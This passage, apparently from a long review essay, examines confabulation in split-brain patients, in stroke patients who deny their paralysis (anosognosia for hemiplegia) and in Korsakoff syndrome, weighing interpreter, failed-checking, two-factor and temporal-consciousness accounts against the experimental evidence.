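A person who fits events into a story may also remember things that belong in the story but never happened. After looking at photographs of a picnic, for example, someone might "recognise" a picture of a hamper that was not among them. Elizabeth Phelps and Gazzaniga tested this in 1992 by showing two split-brain patients a set of scenes with a common theme, and later asking each hemisphere to tell those scenes from new ones. The right hemispheres did well, but the left hemispheres did worse than chance, according to Roser and colleagues, because they often mistook new scenes that fitted the theme for ones they had seen.

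Metcalfe, Funnell and Gazzaniga (1995), in *Right-Hemisphere Memory Superiority*, followed this up with six experiments on one patient whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Again the right hemisphere was better at rejecting new items that resembled the old ones, whether they were abstract shapes, faces or words from the same category.

People seem unlikely to make up a story about abstract shapes, so the left hemisphere may have confused them simply because it stores visual detail less precisely. Corballis reviews other tests in which the left hemisphere did as well as the right at judging what an object was, but worse at judging exactly where it was. Poor visual detail can't explain the errors with words, though, since language is the left hemisphere's strength. So the word lists are better evidence for an interpreter than the pictures.

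The results with faces are also hard to reconcile. In the guessing task, the right hemisphere seemed to look for patterns in faces, but in the memory task the left hemisphere confused similar faces. These studies were small and may have involved different patients. Still, if a single habit of interpretation caused both matching and false recognition, one would expect the same hemisphere to show both with the same kind of material.

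### Making hypotheses and rejecting them

The memory experiments can also be read as showing that the right hemisphere is good at rejecting plausible candidates. This fits the proposal by Marinsek and colleagues that the left hemisphere forms hypotheses and the right rejects them. They base it on studies of split-brain patients, brain damage, delusions and healthy people.

Deglin and Kinsbourne studied patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, which can temporarily suppress one hemisphere. They told the patients that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, then asked whether Zambia has a flag. With the right hemisphere suppressed, one patient answered that it did, since every state has one, but with the left suppressed the same patient replied, "how can I know whether it has a flag or not?" Patients relying on the left hemisphere generally followed the premises even when these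 contradicted what they knew, and answered faster and more confidently than before treatment.

Other studies tested whether people revise a conclusion they have already reached. Brownell and colleagues gave people two sentences that made sense together, one of which was misleading by itself. Patients with damage to the right hemisphere drew fewer correct conclusions than healthy people, especially when the misleading sentence came first. Miller's group had split-brain patients judge stories in which a character meant either to help or to harm. The patients seemed to judge quickly by how dangerous the situation was, and did not change their minds when they learned what the character had intended. Patients who deny that they are paralysed often have damage to the right hemisphere too.

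Of the three accounts, this proposal is closest to failed checking, because it treats a bad explanation as one the right hemisphere should have caught. It gives little support to the idea of a system dedicated to explaining one's own actions, since its left hemisphere makes hypotheses about flags, magic tricks and other people's motives. That role looks like the general reasoning of the inference account.

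The surgery would have deprived P.S. of both information and a way to check his explanations, so the shovel trial can't show which loss produced his story. The stories about helping and harming are more useful here, because the speaking hemisphere received all the relevant facts and still seems to have kept its first answer.

The strongest evidence against the proposal comes from two studies by Tsujii and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the left or right hemisphere in healthy volunteers. The volunteers then judged arguments whose logic conflicted with their beliefs. If it is the right hemisphere that checks conclusions against real-world knowledge, disrupting it should have made people rely less on their beliefs, but they relied on them more. Disrupting the left hemisphere eliminated the influence of belief.

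Marinsek and colleagues reply that the right hemisphere may also suppress irrelevant information, including beliefs that get in the way of logic. Perhaps it does, but this makes the proposal much harder to test, because if the right hemisphere can both bring in real-world knowledge and keep it out, either result fits. They also say that the pulses may not have affected the brain as intended, and call for further studies with other methods of stimulation.

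Another difficulty is that split-brain patients do not become deluded, although the operation has supposedly cut the left hemisphere off from its checker. Marinsek and colleagues answer with the psychologist Max Coltheart's theory that a delusion needs both a strange experience to explain and a failure to reject the bad explanation. They suggest that split-brain patients have only the failure. A left hand that acts for reasons the speaking hemisphere doesn't know might seem strange enough, but outside the laboratory both hemispheres usually see the same things, so there is rarely much to explain. Marinsek and colleagues also think the left hemisphere can do some checking itself, and they describe the difference between the hemispheres as one of tendency. On that weaker version, cutting the corpus callosum would make false explanations more likely but not inevitable, which fits the patients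 who said they had seen nothing.

### Finding patterns and giving reasons

*Creative brains*, an article on how people design things, describes the interpreter as a "pattern completion system" that can't tolerate uncertainty. If that is right, P.S. explaining the shovel and a patient guessing "bottom" are both connecting scraps of evidence into something that makes sense.

The main evidence that explaining one's actions and looking for a rule in a sequence are the same ability is that both usually come from the left hemisphere. But so do speech and most problem-solving, and nobody concludes that those are the same. The two tasks also make different demands, since looking for a rule requires keeping track of recent events, while P.S. had only one event to explain and used his general knowledge about chickens. Someone had also asked him for a reason, but nobody asks patients in the guessing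 task to justify their guesses.

A memory load might help to separate the two accounts. If people give reasons by the same process that makes them match, a load that stops them matching should also make them more willing to say "I don't know why I did that". Under the failed-checking account, they would probably be less willing to say so, because remembering something else leaves less attention for rejecting a bad reason. If the load stopped the matching but left the reasons unchanged, matching and giving reasons would probably be separate abilities.

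Gazzaniga's argument has a problem whether or not finding patterns and giving reasons are the same ability. If they are, the interpreter also deals with flashing shapes, light switches and burning logs, and it is hard to distinguish from general reasoning. If they are not, the guessing, memory and causation experiments provide little evidence about the system he inferred from P.S., and the case for putting that system in the left hemisphere again depends on what patients say when asked why they did something.

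## Patients who deny that they are paralysed

Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia do not acknowledge that brain damage has paralysed one side of their body. P.S. gave a false reason for something his hand had done, but these patients give false reasons why a hand has not done something, or insist that it has.

*Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022) describes a 53-year-old teacher who had lost the use of her right arm and leg after a stroke. When a doctor asked whether she found it difficult to drink from a glass with her right hand, she said "not very much". She said much the same about washing her hands, although she admitted that clapping was difficult. She, her eldest daughter and a physiotherapist also rated how much trouble she would have with a list of everyday tasks. Her ratings differed from theirs by 18 points, and a gap of about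 6 is enough to suggest anosognosia.

Other patients go much further and claim to have clapped when only one hand moved. In one published interview, the examiner asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand with the paralysed one, then asks whether they did. If the patient says yes, the examiner says this is strange because he did not see it happen.

Patients who accept that the arm stayed still may give an excuse, such as Moro and colleagues' example of a patient who says that pain prevents the movement. Gainotti (2026) writes in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that these excuses are often implausible, and that the same patients usually admit to less serious ailments.

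Someone whose speaking hemisphere had no information about the paralysis might well blame pain for not moving an arm, much as P.S. talked about the chicken shed. But P.S. had no way to find out about the snow, whereas these patients can look at the arm, try to lift it and listen to their doctors. An explanation of anosognosia has to account for why none of this changes their minds.

### How common it is

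The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia in 1914 for patients who "seem unaware of or ignore" their paralysis (translated by Pia and Berti in *Anosognosia*). Similar observations are much older. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) cites a letter by the Roman philosopher Seneca about a woman who had suddenly gone blind and kept asking her keeper to take her out because, she said, the house was dark.

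Estimates of how many patients deny their paralysis vary widely. In the studies collected by Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, the figure for patients with right-sided brain damage runs from 15% to 58%. One reason is that researchers draw the line in different places. Many use a four-point scale by the neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues:

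- 0: the patient mentions the paralysis when asked a general question about their health.
- 1: the patient mentions it only when asked about the strength of the limb.
- 2: the patient admits it only after an examination has demonstrated it.
- 3: the patient never admits it.

Baier and Karnath examined 128 stroke patients. Of these, 23% scored 1 or more, but only 9% scored 2 or 3. Of the 17 who scored 1, 16 had first mentioned another symptom of the stroke, apparently because it worried them more, and they agreed at once that the limb was weak.

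Most patients recover their awareness. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, cite rates of unawareness after right-sided brain damage of 32% very soon after the stroke, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months.

The answer also depends on whether researchers ask about the limb or about what the patient can do with it. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, assessed 64 stroke patients, 42 with damage on the right and 22 with damage on the left. The percentages that Aimola Davies and colleagues give for this study correspond to these numbers of patients:

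| Unaware of | Right-sided damage | Left-sided damage |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of the arm | 12 of 42 | 0 of 22 |
| Paralysis of the leg | 12 of 41 | 2 of 22 |
| Difficulty with daily tasks | 22 of 42 | 3 of 22 |

Some people acknowledge the paralysis but not its consequences. An 89-year-old woman who used a wheelchair rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten, but still insisted that she could walk upstairs if the staff would let her. Patients who know they are paralysed can also seem unaware of it when asked which tasks they can do. A man with a paralysed right side told Aimola Davies and colleagues that he could tie a handkerchief to a ring, which normally takes two hands, and then did it with his left hand alone.

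### Whether right-sided damage is special

Both of Babinski's patients had damage to the right hemisphere, and he wondered whether anosognosia occurs only after such damage. It can also follow damage to the left hemisphere, but studies typically find it far more often after damage to the right, as Marcel's did.

Some of the difference comes from how researchers identify these patients. Interviews require speech, which left-hemisphere damage often impairs. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, reviewed 25 studies of left-sided damage and found rates from 3.6% to 50%. In one of these studies, Cocchini and colleagues could interview only 20 of 42 patients, and 2 of the 20 denied their paralysis. They could assess 30 with a test that uses drawings of everyday actions and lets patients answer by pointing to a scale,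 and 12 of the 30 overestimated their abilities.

This raises the rate from 10% to 40%, but not necessarily because patients who cannot speak are more often unaware. The drawings show tasks, and more patients misjudge their ability to do tasks than deny the paralysis itself, as the table shows.

Doctors can also study unawareness of paralysis in patients who have not had a stroke. Before epilepsy surgery, they sometimes inject a barbiturate into an artery that feeds one hemisphere, to find out which side handles language and memory. The drug briefly disables that hemisphere and weakens the opposite side of the body. Gilmore and colleagues found that all eight patients remembered the weakness after a left-sided injection, and none did after a right-sided one. Later studies found a smaller difference or none. In one, 94% of patients were unaware of the weakness after a right-sided injection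 and 86% after a left-sided one. In another, the rate was 66% for both.

Another possibility is that in some people with anosognosia after left-sided damage, the hemispheres have swapped roles. Baier and colleagues described a right-handed woman who denied that her right side was paralysed and ignored things on her right, but whose speech was intact. A scan showed that she used her right hemisphere for language. Swapped roles could explain individual cases but seem unlikely to account for rates as high as those in the barbiturate studies.

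Gainotti's 2026 review concludes that the right hemisphere has a greater role and that the methods alone do not explain the difference. He had already argued in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2023) that this role need not concern self-awareness. He compared unawareness of paralysis with unawareness of neglect, a common result of right-sided brain damage in which people fail to notice things on their left. He reasoned that if the right hemisphere were specialised for awareness of oneself and one's body, patients should be less aware of the paralysis than of the neglect. Studies that assessed both in the same patients found that they were less aware of the neglect. In Bisiach's study, 12 of 36 patients were unaware of their paralysis, but 28 of 32 were unaware of their visual problems.

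Gainotti's explanation is that the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously than the left, which has language. But neglect may be easier to overlook than paralysis. A person who doesn't notice the left side of a room has nothing to alert them to what they are missing, while a paralysed arm fails every time the patient tries to use it.

### An explainer that hears nothing

In his 2000 review, Gazzaniga proposed that in anosognosia the interpreter in the left hemisphere is intact but receives nothing from the damaged region that used to keep track of the left arm, not even a signal that something is wrong. This explanation does not place self-awareness in the right hemisphere. It resembles Geschwind's suggestion that the speech area needs a signal even to report a blank.

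Daini (2019), in *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, developed this into a theory of "disconnection from the left interpreter". She wanted to explain why it is mainly right-sided damage that makes people unaware of their disabilities, even though the left hemisphere is the more active when healthy people make judgements about themselves. She proposes that a left-sided lesion disturbs only connections within that hemisphere, while a right-sided lesion also disturbs the right-to-left connections on which the interpreter depends. The lesion need not touch the corpus callosum, because damage elsewhere in the right hemisphere can upset the balance between the two sides. Daini presents no new patients and says that the theory still needs to be validated.

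Split-brain patients are a problem for this explanation. They have lost almost all communication between the hemispheres, but when something happens on their left, they usually say that nothing was there. A paralysed patient who claims to have clapped is reporting something that did not happen, and a lack of information alone does not produce such a report.

The left hemisphere of a paralysed patient can also receive information about the paralysis in other ways, such as hearing about it from a doctor. Neglect might prevent the patient from seeing the arm, but Gainotti's 2026 review cites studies in which patients went on denying their weakness when the examiner showed them the limb on their right, where they could see it normally. If disconnection were the only cause, this information should have ended the denial. The test is imperfect, though, because a motionless arm looks the same whether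 or not the patient could move it.

### A movement that never came

Several researchers have looked for the cause in how the brain monitors movement. When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the motor system predicts how the movement will feel and look. A mechanism that some researchers call a comparator checks this prediction against feedback from the senses. If the arm stays down, the two don't match and the person notices.

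The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that these patients never form a proper intention to move, so they make no prediction for the motionless arm to contradict. Another possibility is that they do intend to move and predict the movement, but the brain fails to compare that prediction with what the arm actually does, so they experience the planned movement as a real one.

In 2005, Berti and colleagues compared the brain damage of paralysed patients with and without anosognosia. The damage that distinguished those with anosognosia was largely in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. This suggests that the brain uses some of the same tissue to plan actions and to monitor them.

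In 2008, Fotopoulou and colleagues tested the role of intention. Four patients with anosognosia and four other paralysed patients looked at a lifelike rubber hand in place of their own left hand. In some trials they tried to raise their hand, and in others they expected the experimenter to lift it. When the rubber hand stayed still, the patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that it had moved if they had been trying to raise their own hand. The other patients did not make this mistake. The result favours the version in which patients form an intention, since an intention that never formed could not have affected what they reported.

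If planning a movement can feel like making it, a patient who says "I clapped" may be accurately reporting a false experience, and no interpreter has to invent anything. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Reality Monitoring in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, consider a related difficulty in telling what one has imagined from what has really happened. Someone with this difficulty might imagine raising an arm and later mistake this for a memory. According to Pacella and colleagues, these patients have this difficulty with more than movement, so a faulty comparator in the motor system can't be the whole explanation.

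A false experience of movement also lasts only a moment. It might explain why a patient says that his arm has just moved, but not why he expects to drive home from the hospital. Marcel and colleagues found that some patients did not notice their failures to move as they happened but knew in general that they were paralysed, and others showed the reverse.

### Failing and learning nothing from it

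Marcel's team asked patients to estimate how well they could do various tasks, had them attempt three that need both hands, and then asked for new estimates. Some still overrated themselves just after failing. According to Marinsek and colleagues, all of these patients had damage to the right hemisphere. Some patients in Marcel's study had not noticed the failure. Others noticed it but soon forgot it, and it did not seem to change their long-term picture of their own body.

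Willanger and colleagues had seen something similar among 55 patients with right-sided strokes. Eleven admitted the paralysis once the examiner demonstrated it, but the admission usually did not last. Another 14 still denied the paralysis after at least three demonstrations.

These observations are the main reason to apply Coltheart's two-factor theory of delusions to anosognosia, as Martin Davies, Anne Aimola Davies and Coltheart did in 2005. The first factor misleads the patient about the arm. It could be a loss of feeling, neglect or a faulty comparator, and it can differ from patient to patient. The second factor is the failure to reject the resulting belief.

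If the theory is right, people can have the first factor alone, and those who do are not deluded. A patient who cannot feel her arm might still work out from what she sees and what the doctors tell her that it is paralysed. Coltheart and his colleagues reviewed patients who had the same neurological symptoms as deluded patients but no delusion, and suggested that an intact right frontal lobe had protected them. A study summarised in *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* also fits the theory. In that study, unawareness soon after a stroke was associated with damage to the insula, a part of the cortex folded deep inside each hemisphere, and to nearby structures. Patients whose unawareness persisted tended to have additional damage, including in areas that support memory.

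Two-factor theory closely resembles Hirstein's combination of a knowledge error and a checking error, and it attracts similar criticism. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) argue that the second factor is redundant. *Measles, magic and misidentifications* defends the theory against other critics, who attacked its treatment of the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a relative. A second factor is harder to do without in anosognosia, because the evidence against the patient's belief is plain and often repeated. But the theory does not settle what the second factor is. A patient who sees that he has failed and then forgets may be able to reject a false belief as long as he remembers the evidence.

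Pacella and colleagues suggest that several faults have to coincide. They studied 174 people with a paralysed left arm after a right-sided stroke, of whom 95 had anosognosia. From scans of the damage, they estimated which bundles of fibres each stroke had disconnected. Three networks stood out:

- a premotor loop, involved in planning and monitoring actions;
- part of the limbic system, which deals with emotion and memory;
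- an attention network that picks out important events.

The best predictor of anosognosia was the combination of these disconnections and direct damage to the cortex and the structures beneath it. No single disconnection explained the condition.

This disconnection differs in kind from the one that Daini proposed. The fibres that Pacella and colleagues identified connect regions within the right hemisphere and don't include the corpus callosum. The largest study of such lesions therefore gives her theory no direct support, though it doesn't refute it, because the theory allows for lesions elsewhere. The team only inferred the disconnections from the position of the damage and did not observe them. Every patient had a right-sided stroke, so the study can't show whether damage to the matching networks on the left would have the same effect.

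### Cold water in the ear

Cold water in one ear stimulates the organ of balance and briefly increases activity in the opposite hemisphere. Bisiach and colleagues tried this on a woman who believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. After they put cold water into her left ear, she said the arm was her own and continued to say so for up to two hours. Ramachandran later obtained the same result.

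Her belief was about who owned the arm, but the treatment can also remove a denial of paralysis. Ronchi and colleagues used it on G.B., an ambidextrous patient with left-hemisphere damage and a paralysed right side. G.B.'s score on Bisiach's scale fell from 3, the most severe, to 0, and the improvement lasted two days.

Water in the ear gives patients no information about their arm. Since these patients could describe their condition correctly almost as soon as the treatment took effect, the stroke cannot have destroyed everything they needed to do so. The water must have made something usable again, which could have been information about the arm, the ability to check a belief against that information, or both. On Gazzaniga's account, the revived right hemisphere would start sending information to the interpreter. Marinsek and colleagues take Bisiach's result as evidence that the right hemisphere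 updates beliefs, but the result alone isn't enough to show which explanation is correct.

Attention may also have played a part, because G.B.'s neglect improved as well. A patient who starts to notice the paralysed side has new evidence and might give up the false belief by ordinary reasoning. A more informative experiment would test, while the effect lasted, whether patients could feel and attend to the arm, and whether they had become better at giving up false beliefs unrelated to the body.

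### Denial as a defence

Babinski noticed that some of his patients who had feared paralysis for years seemed untroubled once they were paralysed. The psychiatrists Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued in the 1950s that such patients are protecting themselves from distress. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before the illness, and found that patients who denied their disability had more often dealt with earlier problems by denying them. But the patients' current behaviour could have influenced what the relatives remembered.

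Personality can't explain the results of the barbiturate tests either. Gilmore's eight patients remembered the weakness after one injection but not the other, although each patient had the same character and motives both times. It is also hard to see why cold water in the ear would weaken a wish to avoid bad news.

Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive or negative emotions in patients with right-sided strokes. The negative emotions made the patients more aware of their paralysis, and the positive ones had no effect. If denial protects people from distress, one might expect negative emotions to strengthen it instead.

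Emotion still seems to matter once patients begin to recover. Gainotti's 2026 review describes a man who became aware of his paralysis by watching videos of himself and was so upset that he tried to avoid further sessions. Avoiding painful awareness in this way might prolong a denial that began for other reasons.

### Knowing without saying so

The evidence is mixed on whether some patients know that they are paralysed. If they do, their denials are not confabulations in the full sense.

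*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* describes people who deny their paralysis in words but act as if they know about it. Moro and colleagues describe patients who admit that they are paralysed but then try to move as if they were not. These cases suggest that what patients say about a paralysed arm and how they act can depend on different information.

Marcel's team asked patients how they would manage tasks they claimed they could do. Some described an ordinary two-handed method, as if both hands worked. Others gave bizarre answers that implied some awareness that an ordinary method would fail.

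But the patients who chose the shoe over the light bulb in the study Hirstein described would hardly have done so if they had known they would fail. Garbarini and Piedimonte (2013) also looked for unspoken knowledge in patients with anosognosia and found none. Probably only some patients have hidden knowledge of their paralysis.

Marcel's team asked patients to rate, from nought to ten, how well they could tie a knot in their present state, and how well the examiner could tie one if he were in that state. Some patients with right-sided damage gave themselves a high rating and the examiner a low one. Berti and colleagues had used similar questions in 1996 and found no difference between the two ratings, so the effect may be limited to certain patients.

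On a strict inference account, the two answers should match, because the evidence is the same. When they don't, something about judging oneself has failed while the ability to judge others survives. Split-brain surgery cannot produce this kind of dissociation. The mismatch still does not prove that self-explanation has a separate system, because patients who have tied knots for sixty years may answer the question about themselves from habit, and reason from the paralysis only when asked about somebody else. The patients were also rating an ability rather than explaining an action. To come closer to the shovel trial, an examiner would have to ask them why their own arm had stayed still, and then why another paralysed person's had.

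## Invented memories in Korsakoff syndrome

Unlike patients who deny a paralysed arm they can see, people with Korsakoff syndrome tend to be wrong about things they can't check by looking, such as what they did yesterday or how long they have been in hospital. They mostly invent events, not reasons for their own actions, so their cases bear less directly on Gazzaniga's interpreter than the shovel trial does. But researchers have closely tested rival explanations of these inventions, and some patients act on what they invent.

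### What the syndrome takes away

Korsakoff syndrome is caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). The deficiency first brings on Wernicke encephalopathy, which causes confusion, unsteady walking and abnormal eye movements. Thiamine can prevent lasting damage if doctors give it quickly, but they often miss the diagnosis. The memory loss that remains is Korsakoff syndrome. *A Clinician's View of Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome* (Wijnia, 2022) cites figures in which alcohol accounted for 400 of 434 cases of the encephalopathy. Other cases follow weight-loss surgery, anorexia or severe vomiting in pregnancy.

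Patients can barely form new memories of what happens to them. They also lose memories from before the illness, which doctors have observed since the earliest descriptions of the syndrome (Race, 2012). The loss can reach back decades, though childhood memories usually survive best.

Other abilities can remain almost intact. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes F, a 47-year-old secretary whose IQ was 115, the same as his estimate of her IQ before she fell ill. Her score on an index of memory, where 100 is average, was below 50. But many patients have some trouble with planning or the order of events, and Wijnia adds that they often don't recognise their own disability.

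### A man who thought it was 1976

Kopelman's main case is C, a 61-year-old who drank a bottle of whisky a day. A neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. About ten weeks later he told an interviewer that he had been in the hospital for two days. He said he was not on any "projects" at the moment but had been working with chickens, weighing them and checking their quality. At other times he told the staff about his family and career.

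| What C said | What was true |
|---|---|
| The year was 1976 | It was the early 2000s |
| He was near the coast of Essex | He was in central London |
| His brother had emigrated, so they had not met for a long time | His brother visited every week |
| He had recently married a woman in Lancaster | He had married long ago and had long been separated |
| He had worked as an aircraft technician the year before | He had done that job about 30 years earlier |

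Much of this is real memory with the wrong date. Schnider (2003), a review of research on confabulation, says that the stories of patients who confabulate spontaneously always contain elements of true events, however invented they seem. But C seems to have put together pieces from different years rather than simply living in 1976. He named Richard Nixon as the American president and Margaret Thatcher as the British prime minister, although Nixon resigned nearly five years before Thatcher took office. He also gave his age as 42, but he was in his mid-thirties in 1976.

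Some of C's remarks were explanations. He cited his brother's emigration to account for visits he could not remember, and he said he was living in the hospital because it was his normal accommodation. A stranger who had never seen the brother, and who knew only that C slept in the hospital every night, might have guessed the same. If C was guessing in this way, the inference account only has to explain why he did not treat his answers as guesses.

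### Answering and acting

Clinicians have long suspected that there are two kinds of invented memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like inventions from "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory. In 1987 Kopelman gave the distinction its modern terms. A *provoked* confabulation is a false answer to a question that tests memory, and a *spontaneous* one occurs without such a prompt.

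Kopelman suggested that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory. Healthy people make similar mistakes when they retell a story after a long delay, because remembering always involves some reconstruction, and a weaker memory leaves more to reconstruct.

It is hard to be sure that a remark is unprompted, since even an examiner's presence might prompt it. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation at least once. For example, a man who said he was going to address parliament would qualify if he packed his suitcase for the trip. This criterion also addresses doubts about whether patients believe what they say, much as the choice between the shoe and the light bulb did for paralysed patients.

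To measure provoked confabulation, the team read out a list of words several times and counted the false ones that patients added when they tried to recall it. Healthy people add about one. The team gave the test to 16 patients with severe memory loss from various causes, and their results divide like this:

| | Added more false words than normal | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on invented memories | 4 | 2 |
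| Never did so | 7 | 3 |

About two thirds of each group added too many false words, so acting on invented memories does not seem to be a severe form of giving wrong answers. One of the two patients in the top right corner was a 58-year-old woman who added no false words and was astonished to hear that she had learned a list. Yet one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to look after her little boy, who had not been fed, although all her children were adults.

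Sixteen patients are too few to settle whether confabulation has two types, and some researchers still reject the division, according to *Confabulation Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*, an article in Psychiatric Times. Only one of the 16 had Korsakoff syndrome. He added ten false words but never acted on an invented memory.

*Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* describes interviews with the largest group of Korsakoff patients, 42 people who had long had the syndrome. They confabulated more than healthy people did, mostly about events in their own lives. These confabulations were mainly provoked, because the interviewers asked questions.

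The spontaneous kind is more typical of the first weeks. Kopelman summarises five further patients, four of whom had confabulation recorded in their early notes. F's was "profuse" when she entered hospital and stopped within about a month. G's had gone after three months. K confabulated spontaneously at first but was not doing so seven years later.

Their memories did not recover as quickly. F scored below 50 on the memory index after she stopped confabulating, and G still did not know where he was or what day it was. So severe forgetting is not enough to make someone confabulate, even in a disease that the American diagnostic manual classifies as a "confabulating" type of memory disorder.

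*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* lists burst aneurysms, head injuries, encephalitis and dementia among the other causes of confabulation, which occasionally occurs in healthy people too. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a woman who says she spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital. Since other diseases can cause confabulation, and Korsakoff patients can stop confabulating while their memory stays poor, confabulation probably depends on damage beyond that which impairs memory, and several diseases can cause this additional damage.

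### Memories that don't belong to the present

Schnider proposes that old memories come to everyone's mind, and that a healthy brain suppresses those irrelevant to the present. If that fails, a mother who remembers her child being hungry years ago thinks the child is hungry today.

To test this, Schnider and colleagues showed patients a run of 120 drawings and asked whether each one had already appeared in that run. Eight drawings came up six times each and 72 came up only once. An hour later they repeated the task with the same drawings but chose a different eight to repeat. They told the patients to forget the first run and judge only the second. By then every drawing was familiar, so a patient had to tell whether it was familiar from the last few minutes or from an hour before.

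They scored each person by the increase in false alarms, allowing for how often the person correctly recognised a repeat:

score = FP₂/H₂ − FP₁/H₁

Here FP is the number of false alarms, H is the number of repeats correctly recognised, and the subscripts give the run. Suppose a patient recognises 36 repeats in the first run, with 2 false alarms, and 32 in the second, with 12. The score is 12/32 − 2/36, or about 0.32. Someone who is equally accurate both times scores zero.

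Five of the six spontaneous confabulators took this test, and all five scored higher than any other patient or healthy volunteer. The remaining patients scored about the same as the volunteers, although their memories were as poor as the confabulators' on other tests. The confabulators did as well as the other patients in the first run, so they had stored the drawings. The score was unrelated to how many false words people added to the list.

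Studies in this field rarely separate patients so clearly, but the groups were small and none of the spontaneous confabulators had Korsakoff syndrome. Most had damage around the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, from aneurysms or injuries. Asaf Gilboa and colleagues later gave a similar task to patients with burst aneurysms and reported that it did not reliably identify those who confabulated.

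### Whether patients are filling gaps

If the brain had a system that had to explain everything, one might expect it to fill any gap. Schnider and colleagues tested this by mixing real questions with 15 about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?". On average, healthy volunteers answered 0.8 of these 15 questions, the spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, and two of the five confabulators who took the test answered none.

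C did fill gaps. His assessment included questions that most people would answer with "I don't know", and he answered unusually many of the ones about his own life. Wijnia also regards filling gaps as typical of Korsakoff patients. The results are compatible if people fill gaps only where they have material to fill them with. C could draw on a lifetime of memories to describe last year, but nobody has memories of Princess Lolita.

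Making up an answer also seems to require some intact mental abilities. Wijnia describes patients who never fully emerge from the Wernicke stage, function at a lower level than most people with Korsakoff syndrome, and typically answer "I don't know". Among Schnider's patients, those who added more false words also recalled more true ones and listed more words in a verbal fluency test. The team suggests that patients who search their damaged memory harder find more of both true and false words.

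### Searching memory and checking the result

According to other theories, confabulators search their memories badly or fail to check what they find. In 1996 Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice asked healthy people to think aloud while recalling ordinary events from their own lives. They also got details wrong, but often corrected themselves as they went. Burgess and Shallice proposed that one process specifies what to look for and another checks what comes back, and that damage to these processes leaves the errors uncorrected.

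The psychologist Morris Moscovitch had earlier made a similar distinction between memories that come to mind automatically and those that need a deliberate search. His best-known patient, H.W., had suffered a burst aneurysm. H.W. said he had been married for about four months, though it had been more than 30 years. He also said, correctly, that he had four children, the eldest aged 32. When Moscovitch asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, H.W. replied that they were adopted. He agreed that the story sounded a little strange, but he kept to it.

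H.W.'s adoption story is more like P.S.'s chicken shed explanation than anything C said. It reconciles two things he believed, he gave it immediately, and a stranger could have thought of it without a special faculty. It also suggests that noticing a problem and giving up a belief are separate steps, because H.W. noticed the problem but kept the belief.

Gilboa and Moscovitch added that people get a quick feeling that a memory is right before they deliberately check it, and that confabulators get this feeling about the wrong memories. This brings their view closer to Schnider's, since both now place at least part of the failure before conscious reasoning. The two views still differ on whether the failure is specific to memories from the wrong time.

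Kopelman compared C, who had severe memory loss and marked shrinkage of the frontal cortex, with two people who did not confabulate. D had damage to both temporal lobes, which are needed to form new memories, but none to the frontal lobes. E had large areas of damage in both frontal lobes but none in the temporal lobes. Hirstein's account and two-factor theory would both predict this pattern. But it comes from very few people, and the frontal lobes are large enough that E's damage may not have included the part that matters for confabulation.

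### Losing one's place in time

Gianfranco Dalla Barba, a neuropsychologist, thinks confabulation comes from a fault in what he calls temporal consciousness, the awareness of having a personal past, present and future. He thinks confabulators still have this awareness but mistake habits and long-standing facts about themselves for particular events, as Hirstein's retired office worker may have done with the year-end inventory. If he is right, they should confabulate about the future too, and the woman with the suitcase did confabulate about her plans.

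Dalla Barba's account predicts mistakes about one's own life and about the date, but not about general knowledge. C fits this well, since most of his confabulations concerned events in his life and he did no worse than expected on general knowledge. Kopelman's earlier patient AB does not fit, because she also invented facts about the world. But she had cancer as well as Korsakoff syndrome, and Kopelman suspects that the cancer made her confabulation worse, so she is not a clear counterexample.

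### The pull of wishes

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues have argued that a patient's wishes influence which false memories the patient accepts. In their studies, independent raters tended to judge confabulations more pleasant than the patients' real circumstances. C's stories seem to fit this pattern, since a recent wedding and a job with aircraft are more pleasant than ten weeks on a ward.

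But almost any memory from before a serious illness is likely to be happier than life in hospital, so a patient who picked old memories at random would also seem to be engaging in wishful thinking. The unpleasant cases are therefore more informative. The woman with the suitcase believed that her child was hungry. Another of Schnider's patients told a doctor he was deeply worried that he might not get leave from military duties the next day. C believed that his brother had emigrated, which was worse than the truth, since the brother visited every week. Wishes may favour one false memory over another, but they can't explain why patients accept false memories in general.

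### When the story causes the action

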